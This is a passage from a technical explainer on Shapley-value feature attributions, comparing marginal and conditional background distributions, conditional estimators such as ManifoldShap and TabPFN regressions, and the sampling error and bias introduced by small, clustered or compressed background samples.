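The first term is the marginal attribution, and the second transfers credit between the correlated features. If b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, the model does not use feature 2, but at x = (1, 1) with r = 0.9, feature 1 scores 0.55 and feature 2 scores 0.45. Adding feature 2 first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.9, because a high x₂ usually comes with a high x₁. Adding it second changes nothing, so its score is the average of 0.9 and 0.

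The unused feature can rank first. At (1, 1.5), it scores 0.675, while the feature the model uses scores 0.325. For instances drawn from the same normal distribution, the unused feature has the larger absolute score with probability 1/2 − arccos(r)/π. This probability is 36% at r = 0.9 and approaches one half as r approaches 1.

In a linear model, standard deviations affect conditional attributions but not marginal ones. The expected shift in feature 1 per unit of feature 2 is r·s₁/s₂, so at (1, 1) the unused feature's score doubles to 0.90 if s₂ is 0.5 and halves to 0.225 if s₂ is 2. Scaling both standard deviations by the same factor leaves the scores unchanged.

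Herren and colleagues apply several backgrounds to their four functions, including a correlated normal distribution with correlations of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂, 0.5 between x₁ and x₃, and 0.75 between x₂ and x₃. The scores for −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ at (1, 1, 1) compare as follows.

| Normal background | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlated features, conditional draws | −0.39 | −0.03 | 0.41 |

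The score of the feature with a coefficient of −2 shrinks by four fifths. Keeping x₁ = 1 raises the expected values of x₂ and x₃ to 0.9 and 0.5, and their positive terms offset most of the −2, leaving an expected output of −0.40. The feature with the smallest coefficient, x₃, now has the largest absolute score. Conditioning causes all of this change, since drawing whole rows from the same correlated normal, without regard to the kept features, would give −2.00, 1.50 and 0.50 again because the model is additive.

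The sign of an attribution can also change in nonlinear models. In the function that combines a sine, an absolute value and a square, x₂ scores 0.31 with independent draws and −0.48 with conditional ones.

### The argument from impossible inputs

One argument for conditional draws is that marginal draws create unrealistic combinations of feature values. The model had no training data for such inputs, so training did not constrain its outputs on them. Marginal attributions include those outputs in their averages, so they may reflect accidents of the fitting procedure.

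*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* credits this objection to Frye and colleagues and to Slack and colleagues. It adds that a model could match the true relationship perfectly on all realistic inputs and still have very different marginal attributions from it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, even whole-row replacement put about half the hybrids outside the data distribution, so the objection's factual premises are hard to dispute. But one can dispute whether an explanation should ignore the model's outputs on those hybrids. These outputs are as much a part of the model as any others, and a user who wants to know how the model behaves on unusual inputs has a reason to include them.

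Aas and colleagues rely more on a second argument, about what v(S) means. They interpret it as the best guess someone could make of the model's prediction if they knew only the kept features. If "best" means the smallest expected squared error, that guess is the average prediction conditional on those features. They conclude that ignoring dependence between features can make explanations "very wrong", even for a linear model.

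Whether a marginal score of 0 for the unused feature is wrong depends on the definition of attribution. It is wrong as an estimate of the conditional attribution, which is 0.45, but exactly right as a description of what the formula uses. Marginal and conditional attributions are different estimands, so the distance between them is no basis for deciding which one a user should want.

### The argument from unused features

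Sundararajan and Najmi assume that a feature the model doesn't use should score zero. Conditional attributions satisfy the dummy axiom for the game v, but a feature can change v without affecting the model's output. In one of their examples, the model returns y², and almost every row has x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2. A rare row has x = 5 and y = 5. For that row, x gets half of the 22.5-point difference between the prediction and the average prediction, even though the model doesn't use x.

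They found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The fitting method set seven of the ten coefficients to zero, yet the conditional method gave those seven features non-zero scores. They warn that in a fairness review, such a score could lead someone to believe a model uses a protected characteristic when it does not.

A feature's conditional score can also fall when raising that feature raises the model's output. Sundararajan and Najmi's example is the model 100x + y with three equally common rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The score for y falls from 16.1 at (1, 0) to −7.9 at (1, 1), although the output rises from 100 to 101. The only row with y = 0 also has x = 1, so learning that y is 0 reveals that the output includes the 100 points from x.

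Their claim that conditional attributions fail to add up across models needs a qualification. In the worked example, y scores 22.5 for the model y² and 0 for the model x, but 13.25 for the sum of the two. These scores don't add up because they explain each of the first two models using only the column it contains. When every explanation includes both columns, y scores 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to 13.25. The underlying problem is again that including an unused column in the explanation shifts credit to it from the used one.

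Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum give another argument for marginal draws, based on causality. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* sets it out in the notation of causal inference, which distinguishes observing a value from setting it. Observing that someone is tall changes what we should expect about their weight, but typing a larger number into a program's height field doesn't change the weight field. If the method is meant to measure how the inputs affect the output, it should set the kept inputs and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, as marginal draws do.

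The argument assumes that the inputs to explain are the program's fields. Heskes and colleagues instead want to explain the effects of the real-world quantities, which may influence one another. If feature 1 causes feature 2, then setting feature 1 shifts feature 2, but not the reverse. Feature 2 should therefore be drawn from its conditional distribution when feature 1 is set, and feature 1 from its marginal distribution when feature 2 is set. Analysts need to know the direction of causation, which correlations alone do not reveal.

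### Two models that agree on every real row

Suppose column 2 is an exact copy of column 1, with mean 0. One model returns x₁ and another returns x₂, so they make identical predictions for every real person. At (1, 1), the marginal attributions are (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second, while the conditional attributions are (0.5, 0.5) for both.

Marginal attributions therefore differ between models that give the same output on every realistic input. Conditional attributions are the same for these models, but they depend on which columns are in the table. If the table had nine copies of column 1 instead of one, the only feature the first model uses would get a tenth of the credit, even though the model had not changed.

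*Problems with Shapley-value-based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures* (2020), by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, objects to marginal attributions because they rely on impossible inputs and to conditional attributions because of how they treat redundant features. As Herren and colleagues summarize the paper, it considers Shapley values an awkward fit for explaining models at all. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, argues in reply that the general approach is sound and that users have to decide which version suits their problem. For the copied column, marginal attributions are true to the model's formula, while conditional attributions are true to the information that the columns share in the data.

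This reply is only a partial answer, because users often want both properties. An auditor may want an unused feature to score zero and also want the score to be unaffected by outputs that no real applicant will ever receive. With a copied column, no attribution can always provide both. The first property requires different scores for the two models because they use different columns, while the second requires the same scores because the models agree on real rows.

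### Changing a model where data are rare

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* measures how much a model's behaviour on rare inputs can affect Shapley attributions. Its main test uses two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returns x₁. A second model adds 5x₂ to this output, but only outside a region that contains 99.9% of the data. Both models have a test error of zero.

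The attributions here are interventional, so they account for causal links between features, in this case from feature 1 to feature 2. Without such links, they equal marginal attributions. Feature 1 had the larger absolute score at all 500 test points in the original model, but feature 2 had the larger one at more than half of those points in the altered model.

Purely marginal attributions are at least as vulnerable. The scores below are exact for the instance (1, 1), which lies well inside the region where the model is unchanged. The last row uses ManifoldShap, the paper's proposed method, with marginal draws.

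| Method | Original model: φ₁, φ₂ | Altered model: φ₁, φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.057, 0.943 |
| Conditional | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.575, 0.425 |
| ManifoldShap | 0.868, 0.132 | 0.868, 0.132 |

Only one row in a thousand lies in the altered region, but when one feature is kept at 1 and the other is drawn independently, 15% of the resulting points do. Drawing the other feature conditionally on the first almost never produces a point there. With independent draws, keeping x₁ = 1 gives an average output of 1 in the original model and −0.12 in the altered one, because most of the draws that land in the altered region have a negative x₂.

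ManifoldShap draws absent features as the interventional method does, discards any hybrid outside a chosen region, and averages the rest:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\ X\in\mathcal Z\big]$$

Here do(X_S = x_S) means setting the kept features instead of observing them, and 𝒵 is the allowed region, such as the part of the input space where data are common. Discarding hybrids outside 𝒵 brings back a little of the correlation. At x₂ = 1, hybrids with a very low x₁ fall outside 𝒵, so the unused feature gets an attribution of 0.132 instead of zero. An unused feature is guaranteed a zero attribution only in special cases, such as when 𝒵 is a box and the features have no causal links.

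In the 500-point test of the original model, the unused feature ranked first at 4% of points under ManifoldShap and at more than 30% under conditional attributions. The conditional figure agrees with the arccosine formula, which gives 32% for a correlation of 0.85. In the altered model, the ManifoldShap figure rose to about 10%. Exact ManifoldShap attributions would be the same for both models, so the rise probably comes from estimation.

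A second pair of tests used data on 6,172 criminal defendants and on crime in US communities. As in the test of Neighbourhood SHAP, the classifiers relied only on race for realistic inputs and only on artificial columns for unrealistic ones, but here the two artificial columns were correlated with race. Marginal attributions ranked an artificial column first more often than race because they used impossible inputs. Conditional attributions did the same because the artificial columns were correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most rows and never ranked an artificial column first.

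These tests favour ManifoldShap because it restricted its draws to the same region that the deceptive classifiers used to decide when to rely on race. An auditor would have to estimate that region without knowing where the model changes its behaviour. The failure of the two standard methods doesn't depend on this advantage, and it shows that conditional draws don't fully protect against a model designed to deceive.

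### Estimating a conditional distribution

Marginal draws need only a table of data, while conditional draws need a different distribution for every coalition and every instance. Real datasets rarely contain more than a few rows that match an instance on several features.

Correlated perturbations can be sampled by fitting a multivariate normal distribution to the features, which is a strong assumption. The analyst estimates one mean vector and one covariance matrix, then uses standard formulas to calculate the distribution of some features given the others. A Gaussian copula assumes normality only for the dependence between features, so each feature can keep its own distribution.

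The empirical method of Aas and colleagues uses real rows and gives more weight to those that resemble the instance on the kept features. The weight of row i is

$$w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D_S(x,z_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where D_S is a distance that allows for the features' scales and correlations, and σ is a bandwidth. Neighbourhood SHAP uses similar weights but measures distance on the absent features, which keeps the replacements close to the instance. Here the replacements can be far from the instance, provided that they came from someone similar in the other respects.

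A very large bandwidth weights all rows equally and reproduces marginal attributions. A very small one can give every feature the same score, as Sundararajan and Najmi describe. This happens when no other row shares any of the instance's exact values. Keeping any feature then leaves only the instance itself, so v(S) equals the prediction for every coalition except the empty one. Whichever feature enters first gets the whole difference from the average prediction, and each feature enters first equally often. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise to each value would give body mass index and sex identical attributions. Intermediate bandwidths gave still other attributions, with no clear way to choose among them.

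Matching becomes harder as the coalition grows, so Aas and colleagues recommend the empirical method for coalitions of up to three features and the normal or copula method for larger ones. More flexible generative models learn the conditional distributions from the data. They include the decision trees in shapr's "ctree" option and VAEAC, a neural network that learns to fill in any set of missing values.

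An analyst can avoid the draws by fitting a regression to predict f(x) from x_S and using its prediction as v(S). This works because the conditional average is the function of the kept features that predicts the model's output with the smallest mean squared error. The analyst can fit a separate regression for every coalition, or a single surrogate model that also takes a list of the present features as input. Once fitted, the regressions produce explanations almost instantly.

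### Accuracy of the estimators

Simulations allow direct tests because the true distribution is known. Aas and colleagues simulated ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and explained a model that changes in steps. The mean absolute error relative to the true conditional attributions was 1.18 for marginal draws, 0.38 for a fitted normal, 0.31 for the empirical method and 0.20 for the last two methods combined. The version of TreeSHAP that uses the tree's own row counts also had an error of 1.18, although its developers intended it to account for some dependence.

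They then applied the combined method to a model of mortgage default with 28 features. The method's scores agreed closely with marginal attributions for two features that were almost independent of the rest, but were very different for two strongly dependent ones, including the highest balance on the customer's checking account. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under conditional draws lowered it most under marginal draws.

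Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) make the broadest comparison in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. They simulated eight features at four levels of correlation and found that methods that assumed the correct feature distribution were usually the most accurate. When they replaced normal features with skewed, heavy-tailed ones, the method that assumes normality did worse, and VAEAC was generally second only to the method that assumed the correct distribution. Sampling from the marginal distribution worked well when the features were independent but was often the worst choice when correlations were high. It also did relatively better with only 100 training rows, which are too few to model the dependence well.

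The true conditional attributions are unknown for real data, so Olsen and colleagues score each method by the squared difference between v(S) and the model's prediction, averaged over coalitions and test rows. The conditional average minimizes this score by definition, so the score can rank estimators of conditional attributions but cannot show that conditional attributions are better than marginal ones. The lowest possible score is unknown and above zero, so a score twice as high does not mean an error twice as large.

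In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) repeat the comparison with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes the training rows along with the new ones and predicts without retraining, which makes a separate regression for every coalition much more practical. The table gives scores from both studies, and lower is better. The number after each dataset's name is the average absolute correlation between its numerical features.

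| Method | Abalone (0.89) | Diabetes (0.35) | Wine (0.20) | Adult (0.06) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Normal | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | not run |
| Copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | not run |
| Empirical | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | not run |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Random forest regressions | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| CatBoost regressions | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
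| TabPFN regressions | 1.135 to 1.138 | 0.125 to 0.126 | 0.129 to 0.145 | 0.029 to 0.030 |

The gap between marginal draws and the other methods is by far the largest for the abalone data, where nearly all the shellfish measurements rise together. Low correlations do not guarantee independence, however. In the Adult census data, the numerical columns are almost uncorrelated, but conditional estimators still do better, probably because categories such as marital status and family relationship depend on each other.

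A bad conditional model can perform worse than marginal draws. On the wine data, where lower scores are better, a method that assumed a Burr distribution, which suits some skewed data, scored 0.202, compared with 0.145 for marginal draws. Olsen and colleagues recommend a parametric method only when its assumptions roughly fit. Otherwise, they suggest a generative model or separate regressions of the same form as the model being explained. The wine results support using such regressions, since the model there was a random forest and random forest regressions performed best.

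TabPFN had the best scores on three of the five datasets that Olsen and Christensen tested: diabetes and two versions of the abalone data. On the abalone version that includes the animal's sex, it improved on the previous best score by 3.3% and took 4 minutes instead of about 12 hours, although the times come from different hardware. The models being explained on these three datasets were all smooth. For the wine model, whose output changes in steps, Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as slightly worse than tree-based regressions, but the gap in scores is larger than that suggests. The best TabPFN version scored 0.129 against 0.071 for tree-based regression, and the worst did no better than marginal draws.

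TabPFN's results also depend on how an analyst uses it. On the abalone data, one version scored 6.50 when given the full table once with absent features marked as missing, and 1.14 when used with separate regressions. Olsen and Christensen suspect that TabPFN's training tables seldom had entire columns missing.

In practice, the choice between independent and correlated perturbations may depend on computing time. The Adult data have 14 features and therefore 16,384 coalitions. Explaining the predictions for 162 people took 70 minutes of processor time with marginal draws, 35 days with CatBoost regressions and 98 days with random forest regressions. The fastest TabPFN version took about 11 hours on a graphics card.

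*ExplainerPFN* (2026) aims to go further by estimating Shapley scores with a pretrained network that has no access to the model being explained. However accurate this approach is, it cannot distinguish the two models in the copied-column example, because that requires running them on inputs that never occur in the data.

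## Errors from a small or summarised background sample

Two analysts who both use whole rows of the training data as their background can still get different attributions if they use different samples of 100 rows. Unlike a change of distribution, a new sample from the same distribution changes only the random error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Summaries such as k-means clusters reduce the random error but also change the estimand, and a user who only reruns the explanation will notice the smaller random error but not the changed estimand.

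### Sampling error

An attribution is an average over single baselines, so its sampling error follows the usual rule for averages. If an analyst draws K rows independently, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the sampled score and the exact one, is

$$\text{SE}(\hat\phi_j)=\frac{\text{sd}\big[\phi_j(x;Z)\big]}{\sqrt K}$$

For a linear term b_j x_j, the attribution against one background row is b_j(x_j − Z_j). Only Z_j is random, and its standard deviation is s_j, so

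$$\text{SE}(\hat\phi_j)=\frac{|b_j|\,s_j}{\sqrt K}$$

With 100 rows, the standard error is a tenth of |b_j|s_j. In the earlier example of a model that adds 2 points for every year of age, the applicant's exact score was 20. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the standard error with 100 rows is 3 points, and about 95% of samples give a score between 14 and 26. SHAP's documentation lists 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 rows as reasonable choices. In this example, the standard errors for those sizes are 30, 9.5, 3 and 0.9 points.

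Curved terms can be noisier. For the term x² at x = 2, with a normal background of mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the exact score is 0, and the standard error with 100 rows is 0.57. The sign of the reported score then depends on which rows the software drew.

Checking efficiency does not reveal this error, because the sampled scores still add up exactly to the prediction minus the average output over the sampled rows, rather than the full background. Merrick and Taly criticise earlier methods for not clearly quantifying the substantial uncertainty that small samples add. They keep the separate attribution for each background row, compute the standard deviation of those attributions, and report a confidence interval.

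Two details modify the formula. Software usually draws rows without replacement, which multiplies the error by about √(1 − K/N) for a dataset of N rows. Drawing 100 rows out of 313 lowers the error by 18%, drawing 100 out of 36,000 makes almost no difference, and using every row removes the error altogether. (The dataset is itself a sample from a wider population, which is a separate source of uncertainty.)

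A small background sample can also miss rare values. Suppose a fraud model outputs 1 for payments so large that only 1% of payments exceed them, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary payment should get an attribution of −0.01, but it gets 0 with the 37% of 100-row samples that contain no large payment. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) mentions this risk for random backgrounds and notes that the "first 100 training points" used in many SHAP tutorials are as arbitrary as 100 random ones.

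### When features change places

A small error in the scores can reorder features. Suppose two independent features have exact scores of 1.0 and 0.9, and |b_j|s_j is 1 for both. With 100 rows, the standard error of each score is 0.10 and the standard error of their difference is 0.14. The wrong feature ranks first in 24% of samples, and two analysts with separate samples disagree about the order 36% of the time. With 1,000 rows, the wrong feature ranks first in about 1% of samples.

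Correlation can make ranking errors less common. If the two features have positive coefficients and a correlation of 0.8, a sample with too many high values of one usually has too many high values of the other. The errors in their attributions then usually have the same sign, and the wrong feature ranks first in only 6% of samples of 100 rows.

By the same arithmetic, about 770 background rows are needed to make the gap of 0.1 between the independent features 1.96 times its standard error. An analyst who doesn't know the standard deviations can estimate them from a pilot run of 100 rows.

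For a fixed number of model runs, using more background rows leaves fewer runs for sampling coalitions. Kernel SHAP runs the model once for every pairing of a coalition with a background row, so one explanation with 1,024 coalitions and 100 rows takes 102,400 runs. If there are too many features to try every coalition, the choice of coalitions adds random error. Goldwasser and Hooker show that, when features enter in random order, the variance from this source is inversely proportional to the number of orderings. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on faster approximations, found that Kernel SHAP's error fell at the matching rate, in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, and that a large-sample formula already predicted the error well with a sample size of 256.

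Kernel SHAP reuses the same background rows for every coalition, so sampling more coalitions does not reduce the error from an unrepresentative set of rows. The ordering-based procedure described at the start draws a new background row for each ordering, so sampling more orderings reduces both this error and the error from using only some of the possible orderings.

### An early test on hospital data

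Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, measured sampling error on records of 44,918 intensive-care admissions. They trained a small neural network to predict death from measurements such as age, blood pressure and platelet count. Then they drew 100 random background samples of each size from 100 to 1,000 rows and used each one to explain the model's predictions for the same 13,476 admissions.

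The formula implies that using ten times as many rows should cut the variance of the scores to a tenth. Increasing the sample from 100 rows to 1,000 reduced the variance roughly as predicted, by a factor of 5 to 23 across the 21 features, with a median of 13. For age, the summed variance fell from 153 to 11.

Yuan and colleagues also ranked the features by their total absolute score over all admissions and compared the rankings from different backgrounds. They split each ranking into quarters and measured how consistently features fell into the same quarter, on a scale from 0 to 1. This overlap was 0.87 with 100 background rows and 0.92 with 1,000. A stricter measure of whether neighbouring features kept their exact order rose from 0.43 to only 0.64. Explaining more admissions would not have removed this instability, because each run compares every admission with the same background rows.

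The top and bottom quarters of the feature ranking were more stable than the middle two. Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important features more reliably than the moderately important ones. That may be true, but their overlap measure exaggerates the difference, because a feature can move out of a middle quarter in two directions but out of an outer quarter in only one.

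The study covers one dataset and one network, and it does not identify a best sample size. It recommends using as many rows as computing resources allow and estimating the computing time from a run with 100 rows, since the time grows in proportion to the number of rows.

### Why k-means summaries are stable but shifted

A summary of the whole dataset can replace a random sample. K-means clustering divides the rows into k groups of similar rows and represents each group by its centre, the average of its members. Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.common.gpu_kmeans module*, which adapts SHAP's function, weights each centre by the number of rows it represents. By default it also rounds each coordinate to the nearest value in the data, so that a count of children stays a whole number.

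For a linear term this works very well. The weighted average of the centres equals the average of the data, so apart from rounding the score is exact with any number of clusters. Squares are different because each centre hides the spread inside its cluster. The average square over the data is

$$\mathbb E[Z^2]=\sum_c w_c\,(m_c^2+s_c^2)$$

where w_c is the share of rows in cluster c, m_c is the cluster's mean and s_c² is its variance. The centres keep the m_c² and drop the s_c². Since the attribution of x² is x² minus the background's average square, the score rises by exactly the average variance within clusters, Σ w_c s_c².

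Suppose a column contains the values −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 equally often. Summarising it with two clusters gives centres of −2 and 2. The mean of x² is 4.67 over the data but 4 over the centres, because the centres leave out the variance of 0.67 within each cluster. At x = 2.1, the attribution to the term x² is −0.26 with the full data and 0.41 with the centres, so using the summary reverses the sign.

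For products, the centres lose covariance in the same way. Goldwasser and Hooker's formula for quadratic models has a version for correlated data, whose last term is −½ Σ_k Σ_jk f_jk, where Σ_jk is the covariance of features j and k and f_jk is the model's second derivative. If W_jk is the part of that covariance that lies within clusters, summarising the data changes the score of feature j by

$$\Delta\phi_j=\tfrac12\sum_k W_{jk}\,f_{jk}$$

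Running k-means again usually produces similar centres, because the clustering uses every row each time. The scores therefore hardly vary between runs, but they are shifted by nearly the same amount in every run, so comparing runs cannot reveal the shift.

The shift matters little for a single column, because 100 clusters leave almost no variance inside them, but they leave much more in a table with many columns. A bound from information theory shows that, for d independent normal features, k clusters leave at least k^(−2/d) of the variance within them, averaged over the features. With ten features and 100 clusters, this is 40%. If each feature has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a squared term in the model, using the cluster centres raises the scores by at least 0.40 on average, whereas a random sample of 100 rows gives a standard error of 0.14. Correlated features are easier to summarise,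 so the loss in real data may be smaller.

### Compressing the data

Distribution compression is meant to give the accuracy of a large sample without creating artificial rows. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) call their version "compress then explain" in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*. An algorithm called kernel thinning selects a small set of real rows, which are then used as an ordinary background sample.

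A random sample may contain too many high incomes by chance. Kernel thinning is a method for selecting rows whose errors balance out, so that the averages of many functions over the selected rows are close to their averages over the full data. The goal is to minimize the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest gap between the two averages across a chosen family of smooth functions.

Baniecki and colleagues prove that the error in each coalition value v(S) is at most the model's largest absolute output times this discrepancy, computed from smoothed versions of the two datasets. The last step of the proof also requires the input space to have a volume of at most 1, as it does when every feature ranges from 0 to 1. The bound describes the worst case, so it gives a reason to expect an improvement but no estimate of its size.

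Baniecki and colleagues used neural networks on five benchmark datasets to measure how far scores computed from compressed and random samples differed from those computed from the full validation data. The samples ranged from about 32 rows for a dataset of 1,000 to 128 for one of 20,000. For Kernel SHAP, the average error was 38% to 40% lower with compression than with random sampling on four of the datasets, including two on credit risk. Across all the SHAP and global-importance estimates, compression reduced the error by about 20% to 45% and roughly halved its variation between repeats.

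Sampling error falls with the square root of K, so a random sample would need 2.8 times as many rows to reduce the error by 40%. This agrees with the paper's summary that a compressed sample is as accurate as a random sample with two to three times as many rows. Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 took less than a second, while computing the Kernel SHAP scores for 9,000 predictions with 128 rows took half an hour.

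They also tried clustering, using a method that picks a real row as the centre of each cluster. These centres did not consistently represent the data better than random rows, and often led to larger errors in the explanations. Categorical features are difficult for compression because the algorithm needs numerical distances between rows. Baniecki and colleagues replaced each category with a number based on the outcomes of the rows in that category, which worked in their tests.

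### How often the top features change

Hwang and colleagues tested whether explanations that use random rows, k-means or compression name the same features when they are run again. They trained a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network on each of four datasets, which cover income (ACS Income), loan risk (German Credit), serious late payment (Give Me Some Credit) and the onset of diabetes (Diabetes). They computed every explanation five times with 100 background rows, keeping the model and the person the same but changing the seed that selects the rows. This gave ten pairs of runs to compare for each person.

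They used three main measures of disagreement: the ordinary distance between the two lists of scores, the overlap between the two sets of top three features, and a comparison of the full rankings that gives more weight to the top places. To judge whether a difference was large, they compared it with differences between randomly generated explanations.

The table shows how often two runs disagreed for one of the neural networks, an FT-Transformer, with Kernel SHAP.

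| Dataset | Training rows | Features | Top three differ, random rows | Top feature differs, random rows | Top feature differs, compressed rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 313 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| German Credit | 790 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| ACS Income | 36,768 | 8 | 24% | not given | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 36,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | 32.0% |

"Top three differ" means that at least one feature entered or left the set, so a swap between third and fourth place counts. Most changes on the two small datasets were of this milder kind. On Give Me Some Credit, however, the most important feature differed among the five random backgrounds for 68% of people. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features in that dataset have small scores that are close together, as in the example of 1.0 and 0.9, though they did not measure those gaps directly.

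The same explanations looked stable when judged by the distance between their scores, and practically no pair exceeded the threshold. But the threshold was very lenient, so this is weak evidence of stability. For ten features, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 0.125 on the probability scale, while only 6.7% of the people in Give Me Some Credit had a serious late payment. Scores can change a great deal relative to a typical risk of 0.067 without coming near the threshold.

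The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of bad credit risk, but two runs produced top-three feature lists for that applicant with no feature in common. Over five runs, the score for the number of existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from second to eleventh. No feature made the top three in more than three runs. This case is extreme, since the median applicant had three features that made the top three in at least four runs. But it shows that a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation, and on Give Me Some Credit, the explanations of confident predictions were sometimes less stable than those of uncertain ones.

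Compression helped on Give Me Some Credit but did not solve the problem. This is consistent with the gains Baniecki and colleagues measured, because a 40% smaller error still reorders features whose scores are close. In the example with exact scores of 1.0 and 0.9, an error reduction of that size would lower disagreement between two analysts from 36% to about 21%. Compression looks slightly worse than random rows on the two small datasets, but those figures come from only 79 and 198 people.

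Larger background samples also reduced disagreement about the top three features. On Give Me Some Credit, it fell from 49% to 19% when the number of random rows rose from 100 to 1,600. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows reduced it to almost zero.

On German Credit, the neural networks' top three features still differed between runs in 9% to 13% of comparisons when the background contained all 790 training rows. The background was then identical in every run, so these differences must have another source, most likely the choice of coalitions. Hwang and colleagues warn that their seeds did not fully control this choice, and that one cannot attribute all the disagreement to the background rows. For Kernel SHAP, the warning applies mainly to German Credit, whose 16 features form 65,536 coalitions, of which each run used at most 1,024. The other three datasets have few enough features for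 Kernel SHAP to use every coalition. Hwang and colleagues also ran Permutation SHAP, which averages over orderings, but did not verify that its internal randomness was under control.

K-means gave by far the most consistent results from run to run, as the derivation above suggests. To check accuracy, Hwang and colleagues compared each method's scores with those computed using the full training set as background. On Give Me Some Credit, the average distance from the full-data scores was 0.026 to 0.051 for k-means, depending on the model, against 0.006 to 0.010 for random rows and 0.006 to 0.009 for compressed rows. The top three features differed between the k-means and full-data explanations in 78% to 90% of cases.

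For the neural networks, the sampled and full-data runs sometimes implied different predictions for the same person (by up to 0.216 on Give Me Some Credit), so the background may not explain the whole distance between the runs. The decision tree did not have this problem. Its top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of cases with k-means, 16% with compressed rows and 6% with random rows.

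Hwang and colleagues describe the k-means scores as answers to a different question, not as errors. This distinction makes no practical difference to an analyst who wants to compare a person with the training data, because the reported top three features would usually be wrong and another run would return the same three.

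## How far attributions and rankings move on real tabular data

The small models in the earlier examples show how a background can change an attribution, but not how large the change typically is in practice. Two inequalities limit the change between any two joint-marginal backgrounds if the model's output or slope is bounded, but these limits are often too loose to show whether two features could swap ranks. To find out, an analyst needs tests that keep the model and the instances fixed and change only the background.

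### Two upper limits

Suppose an analyst replaces the background P with another background, Q. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of rows:

$$TV(P,Q)=\max_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\int|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

The distance between two backgrounds is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no rows in common. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) uses this distance to study how attributions respond to small changes in an instance, and the same reasoning works for a change of background.

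If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, as a probability does, its average rises most when the output is 1 on every row that Q makes more likely and 0 on the rest. Even then, the rise is only TV(P, Q), so no coalition value v(S) can change by more than that. An attribution is a weighted average of differences v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S). The two values in each difference can move in opposite directions, and the weights add up to 1, so

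$$|\phi_j(x;P)-\phi_j(x;Q)|\le 2\,TV(P,Q)$$

The gap between two features' scores can change by no more than the same limit between backgrounds, because φ_i − φ_j is also a weighted average, in this case of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over the coalitions S that contain neither feature. If feature i leads feature j by more than 2TV(P, Q) under one background, it must also lead under the other.

Removing a tenth of the rows from a background shifts its distribution by a total variation distance of at most 0.1, so no score can move by more than 20 percentage points. This bound is almost useless for the bank applicant, because it exceeds the entire 18-point difference that the applicant's features share. It can't be much tighter without more information about the model, because with d features, a score in the worst possible model moves by (2 − 1/d) times the distance.

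Total variation also ignores how far values move. If a table records incomes in whole pounds and an analyst adds 50 pence to each, the old and new backgrounds have no rows in common, so the distance is 1, the same as if the analyst had replaced the whole population. A normal distribution is also at distance 1 from the rows it was fitted to, because it gives any finite set of rows a probability of zero.

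The Wasserstein distance takes nearness into account. As *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it, one pairs each draw Z from P with a draw Z′ from Q so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. That average is W(P, Q), which in the income example is only 50 pence. Now suppose the model has bounded slope, meaning that its output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. With the draws paired in this way,

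$$|v_P(S)-v_Q(S)|\le \mathbb{E}\big|f(x_S,Z_{\bar S})-f(x_S,Z'_{\bar S})\big|\le L\,\mathbb{E}\|Z_{\bar S}-Z'_{\bar S}\|\le L\,W(P,Q)$$

and the same step as before gives

$$|\phi_j(x;P)-\phi_j(x;Q)|\le 2L\,W(P,Q)$$

For example, if a logistic regression's predicted probability changes by at most 0.25 per unit and the background is normal with a standard deviation of 1, moving the background mean by half a unit gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.5. No score can then change by more than 0.25. The total variation distance is 0.20, which gives a looser limit of 0.39.

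The Wasserstein limit does not apply to decision trees because their output jumps at each split, so no finite L exists. Neither limit applies to conditional backgrounds. For example, suppose only one row in 1,000 has the instance's job title. Changing that row moves the background by at most 0.001 in total variation but can change the average output for people with that job title from 0 to 1.

### The exact range for one model

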